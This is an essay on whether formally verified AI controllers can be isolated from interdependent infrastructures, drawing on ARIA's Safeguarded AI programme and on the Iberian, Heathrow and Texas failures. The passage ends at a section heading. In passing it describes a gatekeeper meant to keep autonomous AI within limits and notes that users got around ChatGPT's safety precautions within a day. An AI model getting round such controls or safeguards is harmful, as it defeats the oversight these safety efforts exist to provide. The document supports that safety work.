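# Can high-stakes uses of AI be bounded when infrastructures depend on one another?

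## The proposal to verify AI only where failure is worst, and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification. Engineers already use it for aircraft controllers and small, security-critical pieces of software, and a group of AI researchers wants to extend it to advanced AI. One version of that plan would require proofs only where failure does the most damage: in power grids, payment systems, telephone networks, waterworks and laboratories that handle dangerous biological material. AI without proofs would stay in use everywhere else.

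Here, a niche is a set of uses, such as grid control or payment clearing, for which regulators or operators set stricter AI requirements than apply in the rest of the economy. Verified AI is an AI system, or a controller it produced, with a machine-checked proof that it meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. General-purpose AI is a broadly capable model, such as a large language model or an agent built on one, that runs without such a proof.

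The plan is attractive mainly because it saves money. Proofs take a great deal of skilled labour, and an error by a shopping assistant does far less harm than one that blacks out a city. But a power grid depends on telephone lines, software and cloud computing from the wider economy, which would still run unverified AI. The plan therefore needs a boundary around each high-stakes use that keeps failures on either side from crossing it.

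### The guaranteed-safe framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the approach its general form, which has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI system against the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit. For a power grid, the world model would describe lines, generators, demand and weather, and the specification might set a minimum voltage. The verifier would then have to show that the controller keeps the voltage above that minimum in every situation the world model allows.

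The world model is there because harm happens in the world. Without one, a proof can cover only the relation between what goes into the AI system and what comes out of it, and a command to open a circuit breaker is neither safe nor unsafe until one knows what hangs on the circuit. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, wrote out a sample specification of this kind. In words, it reads:

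P(someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would have been unharmed had it done nothing) < 1/10,000

He wanted such a bound to hold for every starting condition in a set of plausible ones. The guarantee does not cover starting conditions that the modellers left out.

A full proof is the strongest kind of guarantee in the framework. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a sound upper limit on the probability of failure or, in harder cases, an estimate of that limit that converges with more computation. They exclude ordinary testing because testers can miss failures. They give the example of ChatGPT, which its developer evaluated for months before release. Users got around its safety precautions within a day.

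Under their definition, the world model should also cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. The model may be coarse and need not describe the whole world, but somebody has to decide where its boundary lies, and the proof depends on assumptions about whatever is outside it.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a controller proven to meet its specification in that model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a grid controller that acts once a second, with ε at one in a million, this lower bound is about 92 percent over a day (86,400 steps) and about 7 percent over thirty days. The true probability may be much higher, since the formula treats every model error as a violation, but the proof doesn't guarantee more than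 the lower bound.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a proof can account for the model's uncertainty, that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that good models are possible, and that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. The last reply is the most persuasive, though making assumptions explicit does not make them true. For human beings and other highly complex systems whose behaviour nobody can predict, they suggest that the modeller specify a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities. The verifier must then show safety for each one. A grid's world model could represent a neighbouring company full of unverified AI in the same way, as a set of things the company might do. A wider set is a safer assumption but makes the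 proof harder to find.

### Why the power grid became the leading example

Advocates based their case on two incidents in the spring of 2025. In April, a ten-hour blackout across Spain and Portugal stopped transport networks and led to at least eight deaths. Weeks earlier, a fire at an electrical substation had closed Heathrow airport for a day and forced airlines to cancel more than 1,300 flights. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) argued that AI could help prevent such events by monitoring weather, demand and equipment together and reacting in milliseconds.

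He also saw a financial benefit. For safety, grid operators keep power stations running below capacity so that they can make up a sudden shortfall. Operators also often burn coal or gas while renewable energy goes to waste, because coal and gas plants are more predictable. Britain's National Grid was spending more than £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand. If a controller could determine how close the grid was to its limits, it could run the grid with less reserve capacity.

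Testing alone would be a poor basis for handing over that job. A controller might pass tests for equipment failure in many kinds of weather and still fail when a transformer overheats in a heatwave just as clouds cut solar output, if no tester had tried that combination. Repairs can also do harm, because engineers who stop a controller from shutting down plants when demand is high may also block an emergency shutdown. Dalrymple proposed instead that specialists, with AI assistance, turn rules such as a minimum voltage or a minimum number of minutes of backup power into equations. A controller would be deployed only after a separate program had checked the proof that it obeys them. He compared this with nuclear power, where regulators often require a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year.

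The argument about testing is stronger than the argument from the two incidents. Dalrymple wrote while the Spanish authorities were still investigating, and he offered no test of whether AI would have prevented either event. But he said explicitly that the guarantee holds only while the controller operates in a context consistent with its mathematical model, and he wanted operators to monitor for departures from that model. When they find one, the system needs a fallback, a simpler mode for when its normal controller or an outside supply is no longer reliable. Dalrymple and colleagues explain why with the example of a self-driving car, whose controller nobody can safely switch off while the car is moving.

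Grids suit the method because people understand them. In his thesis, Dalrymple listed seven criteria for a good first application. These required, among other things, that scientists already understand the phenomenon in outline, that small differences in starting conditions not make it unpredictable, that existing controllers provide a baseline, and that automation bring in hundreds of millions of pounds a year. None of the seven concerned how much the application depends on other infrastructure.

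### ARIA's programme, from gatekeeper to resilience

The thesis was part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In 2024 the programme centred on a gatekeeper, an AI system that works out the real-world consequences of another, autonomous AI system and keeps it within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would help write the world model, search for proofs and train the controller. People would audit the world model and the specification, and a small, verified program would check the proof.

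Dalrymple already aimed this plan at a kind of niche, safety-critical uses and businesses that need reliability, and he set aside entertainment, media, advertising and sales. His larger hope was for a worldwide scientific consensus that developers could, for less than fifteen years, restrict their use of frontier AI to assemblages with quantitative guarantees and still collect enough of the economic benefit to make the restraint worthwhile.

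He modelled the choice as a game between two developers. Each picks a safe design or a mainstream one. For illustration he assumed a 0.6 percent chance of catastrophic accident with safe designs and 50 percent with mainstream ones, and a ten-year period in which safe designs earn 16.9 percent of what mainstream AI would. On a scale where 0 is an accident and 1 is winning the race with a mainstream system that turns out well, a developer's expected payoffs are:

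| Own choice | Other developer chooses safe | Other developer chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each developer does better by matching the other, scoring 0.66 rather than 0.51 if the other is safe, and 0.28 rather than 0.08 if the other is mainstream. Both being safe and both being mainstream are therefore stable outcomes, so a developer needs good reason to expect restraint from the other before showing any. The numbers are assumptions, but they show why Dalrymple put so much weight on consensus.

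By April 2025, ARIA was funding nine British research teams to work on safety-critical applications, two of them led from Oxford (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). That November, ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million award to one organisation to develop the machine-learning part of the workflow. Dalrymple explained in an interview that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and he now expected ordinary commercial progress to deliver many of the capabilities the award was meant to fund soon (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). The programme would instead build general tools for proof, and his leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

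The second cut affected work closer to the programme's original purpose. ARIA dropped its planned call for cyber-physical applications, in which software acts on physical processes such as electricity supply, and turned to cybersecurity, but it let the projects already under way finish. On the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA explains that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

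Nora Ammann, who had by then succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new position in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026. She judged timely international consensus on a gatekeeper "less likely" and made the resilience of society the goal. Cybersecurity comes first, and energy, transport, telecommunications and other physical systems are to follow as the tools mature, though the programme ends in 2027.

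There is good evidence that proofs can work in this narrower field. In an American military research programme called HACMS, formally verified software on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, withstood determined attack by professional testers. The obstacle has been labour. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), estimates that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of that work, since a simple checker can confirm a proof regardless of who or what found it. In a 2025 benchmark, language models produced verified programs from specifications alone for 27 to 82 percent of tasks, depending on the programming language. ARIA has since chosen eight projects, which share £22 million and have aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android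 devices.

In the call, ARIA also acknowledges that such proofs can miss attacks, because a specification may be incomplete or an attacker may use a route that the designers never considered. It excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as power consumption. ARIA estimates that attacks through code alone account for 30 to 40 percent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. By that estimate, even perfect proofs about the code would not prevent the attacks that cause most of the cost.

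These changes make it more important that any boundary holds. Under the consensus that Dalrymple hoped for in 2024, a niche's neighbours would also have had guarantees, at least for their most powerful AI. By 2026, ARIA was planning for verified components surrounded by openly available general-purpose AI, some of it controlled by attackers.

### Three conditions for a boundary

A niche is bounded, in the sense that the proposal needs, if three things are true of it:

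1. Failures outside the niche do not disable it.
2. Failures inside the niche stay inside it.
3. The niche shares no hidden component with the outside.

Each can be tested. To find out whether outside failures would disable a niche, its operator can list everything it draws on and ask what happens when each supply stops. Some of these links are dependencies, which run one way, as when water pumps need power. Others are interdependencies, which run both ways. The grid needs telecoms to carry measurements and commands, for example, and telecoms need power. For each supply, the important figure is the buffer time, which is how long the system keeps working after losing it. A telephone exchange with eight hours of battery would keep working through a six-hour power cut but would fail during one as long as the Iberian blackout.

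Engineers call two infrastructures tightly coupled when there is so little slack in time, stock or substitutes that a failure in one quickly causes a failure in the other. Part of the economic case for AI control of the verified grid is that it lets operators run with smaller reserves, which tightens the coupling. The controller may be more reliable than the people it replaces, but the grid has less time to recover from whatever the controller's model left out.

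We can test whether failures stay inside the niche by supposing that everything in it stops working and counting what else stops. A sequence in which each failure causes the next is a cascade. In the short cascade at Heathrow, a substation failure closed the airport, which affected more than a thousand flights. Proofs can make the first failure rarer, but the airport still depends just as much on its electricity supply. A cascade can also start without an error. A grid controller may keep every voltage within its proven limits by disconnecting a district. If the pumps of the water works are in that district, a correct action inside the niche has caused a failure outside it. The proof can rule this out only if the specification covers the water supply.

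The condition about hidden components concerns common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or flaw, rather than because one brings down another. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October 2026 governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The sites' shared use of PHP was enough to cause this, even if none depended on another.

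Shared components also make backups less effective. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that if two redundant parts each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and fail independently, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². With n at 1,000, that is one in a million. If a single flaw in a shared chip or software library causes all the failures of both, the rate is again one in a thousand, and the second part has added no protection. This is the hardest of the three conditions to check, because a list of components includes only those that somebody knew to look for. An American government commission warned in the 1990s that technical complexity could hide interdependencies until a major failure, and *System and Sector Interdependencies*, a handbook chapter, cites the August 2003 blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario as a dramatic illustration of the difficulty.

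### Four kinds of dependency

Anyone searching for links between infrastructures needs some idea of what those links look like. In *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) sorted them into four kinds. They had in mind recent disruptions such as the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite and the long power crisis in California.

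A system has a physical dependency when it needs the material output of another, as Heathrow needs electricity. It has a cyber dependency when it needs information that arrives over a network. Cyber dependencies have multiplied. In his November 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple pointed out that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires.

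Systems have a geographic dependency when they are close enough together for one local event to disturb them all. For example, a fire in a tunnel can cut both a power cable and a telephone cable that run through it. A diagram of supplies would not show this link, because nothing flows between the two cables. Logical dependencies are the remaining connections, which run through policy, prices or human decisions. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple gave the example of a lockdown during an epidemic, which changes the pattern of demand on the power grid. The health ministry's decision affects the grid's control room even though the two share no site or physical connection.

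The classification matters when choosing a protection because a firewall, verified or not, acts only on cyber dependencies. It does nothing about the tunnel, the lockdown or a shortage of fuel.

### Two extreme answers

At one extreme, niches are separable. Engineers built the grid, the payment system and the water works, and they can list the points where each connects to the rest of the world. At each point, an operator can add stock, a fallback or a barrier, then verify the controller against the worst disturbance that could arrive there. Operators of neighbouring systems can use any AI they like, because the proof already allows for those systems misbehaving. Each newly verified system then adds to the overall protection. Whether proofs can be combined in this way is partly a mathematical question, which depends on what each component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees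 in return. In 2024 Dalrymple's list of questions for his programme's theorists included whether a proof of global safety can be constructed from proofs about the components.

At the other extreme, no high-stakes use of AI can be isolated. *Modeling and simulating critical infrastructures and their interdependencies* (Rinaldi, 2003) described the electrical grid, oil and gas, telecommunications, transport, water and banking as "highly interdependent". If every infrastructure depended on every other, no boundary around grid control could contain everything it needs. Grid operators need telephones, telephone companies need banks, and banks need both electricity and software that suppliers write with general-purpose AI. A serious failure anywhere could then reach a verified controller through a dependency that its world model omits. To protect the most dangerous uses, the verification requirement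 would have to extend to nearly everything else.

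## How grids, telecoms, water, finance and laboratories depend on one another in practice

Almost every infrastructure needs electricity, but a power cut spreads to another system only if it lasts longer than that system can run without the grid. To judge whether a system can be isolated, we therefore have to compare the length of real outages with the time each system can run without the others.

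### What each sector needs, and how long it can wait

Telecoms companies rely mainly on batteries for backup power. Portugal had 13,089 5G base stations at the end of 2024. INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, reports in its article *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula* that their batteries last two to eight hours. Diesel generators support the sites that operators consider critical.

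A buffer time is a stock divided by the rate at which people or machines use it up. If a water tank holds 6,000 cubic metres and its district draws 500 an hour, the taps keep running for 12 hours after the pumps stop. The same is true of batteries, so a telecoms company can lengthen its buffer by using less power. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025), an analysis based on signal data from users' phones, reports that high-capacity 5G radios draw two to three times as much power as a basic 4G radio. If a site with one radio of each kind turned off 5G, its consumption would fall to between a quarter and a third of its usual level, and a four-hour battery would last 12 to 16 hours. This is the best case, because a site also has other equipment to power.

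Backup generators can keep a site running through a long power cut, but only while they have fuel. The Heathrow substation fire also cut off the grid supply of three large data centres. NESO's *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), the official investigation by Britain's energy system operator, records that they kept working on their own generators. The local network company asked them to draw little or no power until it had a transformer back in service, about 25 hours after the supply failed. Fuel deliveries need open roads, working fuel pumps and a way to place the order. Lusa (2026), Portugal's national news agency, reported that after the Iberian blackout a Portuguese parliamentary report called for tested protocols for refuelling generators at critical sites.

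A card payment needs a working till, a telecoms link and a bank's data centre at the same time, so a failure in any one of them stops the payment. In a power cut, a shop whose till has no battery cannot take card payments, even if the data centre has a day's worth of diesel for its generators.

A laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens needs backup power within seconds of an outage, even if its frozen samples could survive for hours. Its freezers warm slowly if nobody opens them. But its extraction fans keep the air pressure inside lower than the pressure outside, so that air leaks in rather than out, and this pressure difference begins to fade as soon as the fans stop.

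| Sector | What it needs from the others | How long it can run after losing them |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Telecoms for measurements and commands; cooling water and fuel for power plants; finance to settle trades | No general figure: plants can keep to their last instructions for a while, but a disturbance that needs a quick response may leave only seconds |
| Telecoms | Power; cooling for equipment; fuel for generators | Two to eight hours at Portuguese base stations, by INESC TEC's figures; no time at all at small city sites without batteries, as Kehoe describes |
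| Water | Power for pumps and treatment; telecoms for remote control | Stored water divided by demand: 12 hours in the example above |
| Finance | Power and telecoms at the data centre, the branch and the shop | About 25 hours for the data centres in NESO's account; no time at a till without a battery |
| Laboratories | Power for freezers and fans; water; telecoms for alarms | Hours for closed freezers; seconds to minutes for containment ventilation |

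These figures vary widely within each sector, so an average for telecoms or water is a poor estimate for a single exchange or district. A planner who wants to mark off a niche needs the figure for each site the niche relies on.

### Italy and Iberia: grids that collapsed before their neighbours did

A blackout in Italy on 28 September 2003 motivated the best-known mathematical model of cascades between networks. In the account that accompanies the model, power station shutdowns disabled parts of the internet, and those failures shut down more power stations. If failures did alternate in this way, two networks that each looked robust could disable one another step by step.

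The official investigation supports only the first half of that story. UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, reported in 2004 that a heavily loaded line in Switzerland had disconnected at 03:01 after current jumped from it to a tree. Swiss operators phoned Italian operators about ten minutes later, and Italy reduced its imports, but not by enough. At 03:25 a second overloaded Swiss line disconnected. The other lines into Italy disconnected within seconds. The Italian grid, which had been importing about a quarter of its power, collapsed about two and a half minutes later.

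No telecoms failure helped cause the grid's collapse. The telephone call got through, but the operators misjudged how urgent the problem was. Two and a half minutes is also too short for most backup batteries to run down. Other infrastructures suffered once the power had gone, and telecoms failures may then have slowed repairs. The Italian blackout is therefore good evidence that telecoms depend on power, but poor evidence for the loop in the model.

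Telecoms can fail without a power cut. Three months later, in Rome, a pipe carrying cooling water to an air-conditioning plant burst and flooded a major Telecom Italia site, causing a small telecommunications blackout.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 followed the same order of events and is documented in more detail. ENTSO-E, which has since taken over UCTE's role, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, which published its conclusions on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, describes the event as the first in Europe in which rising voltage drove the collapse.

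Voltage on a power line tends to rise when the line carries little current. Generators and devices called shunt reactors hold it down by absorbing reactive power, which affects voltage but delivers no net energy. When voltage gets too high, generators disconnect to avoid damage. In Spain, each disconnection removed some of this absorption, so voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

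ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the slides from the panel's press briefing, times the main steps to the second:

| Time on 28 April 2025 (Central European Summer Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of the European grid |
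| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The cascade took 24 seconds from the first of these disconnections to the separation from France. Automatic systems in both countries cut customers off, which is the usual remedy when generation falls short. This could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, because cutting demand leaves the lines even more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage further.

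The panel found several weaknesses behind the cascade, all within the electricity system. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on lines rated at 400, while Portugal allowed 420. The higher Spanish limit left little room before generators disconnected. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond to voltage. Some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Earlier that day, operators had followed a joint French and Spanish protocol to calm oscillations on the grid. This calmed the oscillations but also raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range.

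One finding partly supports Dalrymple's case for faster control. Spanish operators connected shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was in use. They did not have time to connect the rest. The panel also found that many generators had protection settings that departed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. If a controller's proof had assumed compliant settings, its guarantee would not have applied that day.

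The border with France contained the failure much better than the border with Portugal. The lines connecting Spain to France disconnected automatically, so only a small area of south-west France lost service, for a very short time, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. Portugal was tightly coupled to Spain and lost its entire supply, although no Portuguese generators had disconnected until 12:33:18 and the Portuguese government (2026) stressed that all the technical causes lay outside the country.

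Operators had fully restored Portugal's transmission system by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's by 04:00, according to Power Peak Digest, an energy publication. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, reports that the last supplies returned after around 17 hours. All three restoration times exceed both the ten hours in Dalrymple's account and the longest battery life that INESC TEC gives for Portuguese base stations.

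Mobile networks therefore failed in stages. Before the blackout fewer than 0.1 percent of mobile users in Portugal had no service. Within two hours the share had passed 10 percent, and in the evening it exceeded one in three. Kehoe's data show how much the result depended on each company's preparations:

| Operator | Highest share of subscribers without service | Course of the outage |
|---|---|---|
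| MEO | Just over 16 percent | Late and low peak, followed by a short recovery |
| NOS | Nearly 30 percent | Early peak that lasted until power returned |
| Vodafone | Almost 70 percent | Rose in steps and peaked about eight hours after the power failed |
| DIGI | More than 90 percent | Collapsed within four hours and stayed down for more than a day |

Vodafone's steps are what one would expect if groups of sites ran out of battery power at different times. Kehoe suspects that DIGI, which had the newest network, also had a failure in its central equipment in Lisbon. Home internet routers had lost power too, so their users moved to the mobile network, adding demand just as operators were turning off 5G to save their batteries.

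The loss of telecoms then affected the emergency services. Portugal's telecoms regulator, Anacom, reported that callers on fixed lines had great difficulty reaching 112, the emergency number, though it still worked wherever at least one mobile network was available (Lusa, 2025). In Spain, passengers could not use their phones to find a way home after the trains stopped, and rescuers had to evacuate 30,000 to 35,000 people from stranded trains.

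Some services kept running through the blackout. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* cites a newspaper report that hospitals were unaffected because they used generators. Review Energy's *Portugal's critical sectors adopt renewable solutions in post-blackout recovery* reports that air traffic control and airport management in Portugal also remained fully operational. These services depended on electricity just as the mobile networks did, but could run much longer without the grid. Lisboeta News' *Blackout* (2026) reports that a Portuguese parliamentary working group has since proposed that critical infrastructure carry at least 72 hours of backup energy, roughly four times the length of the whole outage.

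The telecoms failures could then have prolonged the blackout, since grid engineers need to talk to one another while restarting power stations. *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, an account of the final report by the German technology outlet heise, mentions communication problems between several local network companies and large grid users during restoration. It also mentions that generators that should have been able to start without outside power sometimes failed to. The communication problems make it plausible that telecoms failures affected the power system in turn. Unlike the loop in the Italian story, this effect would have delayed the recovery and played no part in the collapse.

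### Heathrow: spare supply that took hours to use

Unlike many operators, Heathrow had more than one source of electricity when the North Hyde substation caught fire. The substation had three large transformers. Two carried the load, and the third was kept energised as a backup.

NESO found that the fire at North Hyde was most likely caused by moisture in a bushing, the insulated fitting that carries high-voltage current into a transformer. National Grid, which owned the equipment, had recorded a moisture reading in July 2018 that indicated imminent failure under its own guidance. The bushing should then have been replaced, but nobody acted on the reading. National Grid scheduled routine maintenance several times between 2021 and 2024 but postponed it each time, once because a nearby substation had a defect and North Hyde had to stay in service to cover for it.

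At 23:21 on 20 March 2025, the faulty transformer disconnected and caught fire. The standby transformer took over automatically, and no customer lost power. Fire damage caused a second transformer, next to the burning one, to disconnect 28 minutes later. The standby transformer was more than 30 metres from the other two, but it drew on the same circuit as the second transformer and lost its supply at the same time. Having a separate standby transformer therefore did not prevent the outage, and 71,655 customers lost power.

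Heathrow was one of them, but only in part. The airport took electricity at three independent supply points, two of which stayed live throughout. Generators kept the runways and essential safety systems working, so aircraft could still have landed safely. But the supply point that failed fed some of the terminals, as well as systems that the whole airport needed. At 01:11 the chief operating officer decided to close the airport.

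The other two supply points had power available when the airport shut, and they appear to have had enough capacity to feed the part of its network that had gone dead. The airport's engineers started using them for this at 02:00. By 06:25 they had re-energised all the primary substations there, more than three hours before the equipment at North Hyde that normally supplied the airport came back at 09:49. They confirmed power in every terminal by 10:56 and finished restoring the wider network by 14:23. The two supply points may have been carrying less than a normal day's load because the airport was closed.

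Heathrow had no quick way to use that power. It normally kept its supply points separate because, if they were joined, a fault on the public grid could send damaging currents through the airport's cables. Moving the load from one to another required manual switching across a network with around 300 low-voltage substations. Heathrow had a plan for this and expected it to take 10 to 12 hours. NESO saw no evidence that the airport had rehearsed the unplanned loss of a single supply point.

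Heathrow had accepted this delay because it assumed that a supply point on the public grid would almost never fail. The planning standards do not guarantee any particular level of resilience at a single supply point. In 2023/24 the reliability of supply from Britain's transmission system was 99.99993 percent, equivalent to about 22 seconds without supply in a year. That figure is an average over the whole system, so it can remain very high even when one airport has a long outage.

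A proof about the airport's own systems would have contained the same mistake if it assumed an uninterrupted supply. Asking the electricity operators would not have corrected it. NESO, National Grid and the local network company all knew that North Hyde supplied Heathrow, but said they had not known what losing that supply would do. Heathrow knew the consequence but misjudged the risk, so no company had an accurate view of both.

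Britain recognises 13 sectors of critical national infrastructure, all of which depend on energy. The government keeps its list of critical sites secret for security reasons, so energy companies do not know which of their customers are on it. Officials have been mapping the links between sectors, but when NESO reported in June 2025 they had not finished the step that would show how failures spread between them. An operator who tried to list everything a niche depends on would face the same lack of information.

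The fire also showed that one customer's backup power can help others. The local network company moved about 42,000 customers to other substations within an hour of the outage. By 04:00 it had used all the capacity of the cables it was relying on, and 4,868 households still had no power. Because the data centres could run on their own generators, they could stay off the grid and leave the cable capacity to customers without backup.

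Most of the other effects were small and local:

- Several railway stations closed, but trains on the affected lines kept running through them.
- Fans and water pumps stopped in a rail tunnel at Heathrow, so trains could not reach Terminal 4.
- Two ambulance stations lost the use of their secure drug stores.
- One hospital and four doctors' surgeries had disruption, though NESO found no reports of harm to patients.
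- Backup batteries carried Heathrow's air traffic control equipment for 81 minutes, until its power returned.

The harm from a failure depends on restart time as much as on buffer time, because a system that has exhausted its buffer does not recover the moment the supply returns. At Heathrow, the lasting damage came from the time it took to restart. Staff had to check safety systems before they could let passengers in, and airlines had aircraft and crews in the wrong places after diverting 121 inbound flights. Power was back within hours, but the UK government's *NESO’s North Hyde report* acknowledges that effects on aviation continued for days.

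### Texas and California: gas and power disabling each other

The dependence between natural gas and electricity most closely resembles the loop in the Italian story. Many power stations burn gas that arrives by pipeline and keep little or no other fuel on site. Gas companies in turn use electricity to run wells, processing plants and compressors. A shortage of either can therefore reduce the supply of both.

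*Analyzing the Risk of Cascading Effects* (2013) describes how power cuts in California in 2001 reduced gas production, which left less fuel for gas-fired power stations and made the electricity shortage worse. The power cuts also disrupted the large pumps that moved water for irrigation and the pipelines that carried petrol and jet fuel to Nevada and Arizona. These two disruptions did not feed back into the power shortage, because problems at farms and airports could not quickly make it worse.

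A severe freeze set off the same loop in Texas in February 2021, with far worse results. The joint investigation by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation found that the cold froze equipment at power stations, and also reduced gas production before the grid operator ordered any power cuts. Early on 15 February, the operator began cutting off customers to keep the grid from collapsing. Some of those customers were gas facilities that nobody had registered as critical. The cuts reduced gas output further, which left power stations with even less fuel.

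The grid operator ordered power cuts that lasted almost three days and reached about 20,000 megawatts at their peak. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. Water companies lost electricity and pressure while pipes burst in the cold, and about half of the state's population had to boil tap water before drinking it.

The freeze was also a common cause of the failures, so the loop does not explain all of them. Frozen equipment was the largest single reason power stations failed, followed by fuel problems. Even a grid with no link to the gas industry would have been short of power that week. The dependence on gas made the shortage worse, as did the choice of which customers to cut off.

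Timing explains much of the difference between Texas and Iberia. In April 2025 the Iberian grid collapsed before telecoms companies had used up their batteries, so the loss of telecoms could affect only the recovery. The Texan grid remained on the edge of collapse for days, long enough for power cuts to reduce gas production, which in turn reduced the supply of electricity. A feedback loop between two infrastructures makes an emergency worse only if it takes effect before the emergency ends, and a diagram of their dependencies may not show how long that takes.

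### What the incident databases add

We cannot use disasters like these to estimate how often failures spread, because people remember and investigate them for having spread. Researchers from Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to estimate this from press reports. They first presented their results for Europe in *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2009). A journal version, *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010), describes the underlying database. By June 2009 the database covered more than 4,500 serious disruptions from around the world, and the team added new reports daily.

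*The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011), by the same team, draws out what this meant for governments. In the press reports, cascades were not rare, but most of them stopped quickly. They usually started in energy or telecoms and spread one way, to the sectors that depended on them. Two sectors rarely kept disabling each other. Officials, by contrast, had tended to think of cascades as catastrophic, very hard to predict and increasingly likely.

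In practice, most of the damage seems to have come from two sectors, power and telecoms, and to have travelled a short distance. This is hard to reconcile with the view that infrastructures depend on one another so heavily that no boundary could hold. If damage does usually spread this way, the operator of a payment system or a laboratory gains more from preparing for the loss of power and telecoms than from trying to trace every indirect link.

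Press reports are a biased sample, however, and the bias affects some of these findings more than others. Journalists are more likely to cover a failure that spreads. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 failures spread to another sector. If newspapers report all 100 of those but only one in five of the other 900, a database built from their stories will hold 280 failures, of which 36 percent spread. The true share is 10 percent. This bias may explain much of the finding that cascades are fairly common.

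The finding that cascades stop quickly may instead reflect under-reporting. Reporters notice that an airport has closed, but they are less likely to find out that two ambulance stations lost their drug stores. In the Heathrow case, it took an official inquiry to record that. Press reports will often omit small effects two or three steps from the original failure, as well as any delay that a telecoms failure adds to grid repairs. Cascades may therefore travel further, and feed back more often, than the database suggests.

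The press would find it hard to miss a destructive loop on the scale of the one in Texas, though, so such loops are probably rare. They may not stay rare. The European analysis ends with data from 2009, before many companies in these sectors came to rely on the same few cloud providers.

Regulators' records avoid part of the press bias, because companies report to the regulator whether or not the public takes an interest. In Portugal, Anacom counted 87 telecoms security incidents in 2025, 6 percent more than the year before, according to Lisboeta News' *Anacom reports a 6% increase in security incidents in 2025, reaching 87* (2026). Most had outside causes, such as power cuts and natural events, which fits the older finding that energy is a major source of failures elsewhere. The incidents affected 14.6 million subscribers, largely because of the April blackout. That is more than Portugal's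 population, so the count must include some people more than once.

The average incident in Anacom's figures lasted about 37 hours, down from 57 in 2024. Both durations are far longer than a base-station battery lasts, but they don't show that most power cuts outlast the batteries. When a battery carries a site through a short cut, no customer loses service and there may be nothing to report. The figures describe failures that the buffers did not stop, so measuring how well the buffers work would also require counting the failures they prevented.

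Simulations can estimate how often failures spread from one infrastructure to another, but the results depend on an invented network. *Cascading Failure Propagation and Perfect Storms in Interdependent Infrastructures* reports 120,000 simulations on artificial power and water networks for Phoenix, Arizona, each beginning with failures on transmission lines. The failures stayed on those lines in 89 percent of runs, and the loss of power caused no water outage in 96 percent. About 3.7 percent of runs produced large cascades through both systems, which means that most of the failures that reached the water network became large ones.

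## Models of cascades between coupled networks, and why they disagree

The Phoenix simulations estimate how failures spread on one invented pair of networks. Other researchers have looked for rules that hold for whole classes of networks, and their conclusions conflict. In some models, coupling two networks makes both liable to sudden collapse, while in others it makes each safer. If the pessimistic models described real infrastructures, a proof about a grid controller would give much less assurance, because a moderate failure in the telephone network could bring down the grid around the controller.

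All these models represent an infrastructure as nodes, such as substations or telephone exchanges, joined by links, such as power lines or cables. A node's degree is the number of links it has. A cluster is a group of nodes that can all reach one another along working links. The models differ mainly in their rule for when a node fails.

### Percolation: every node needs its partner

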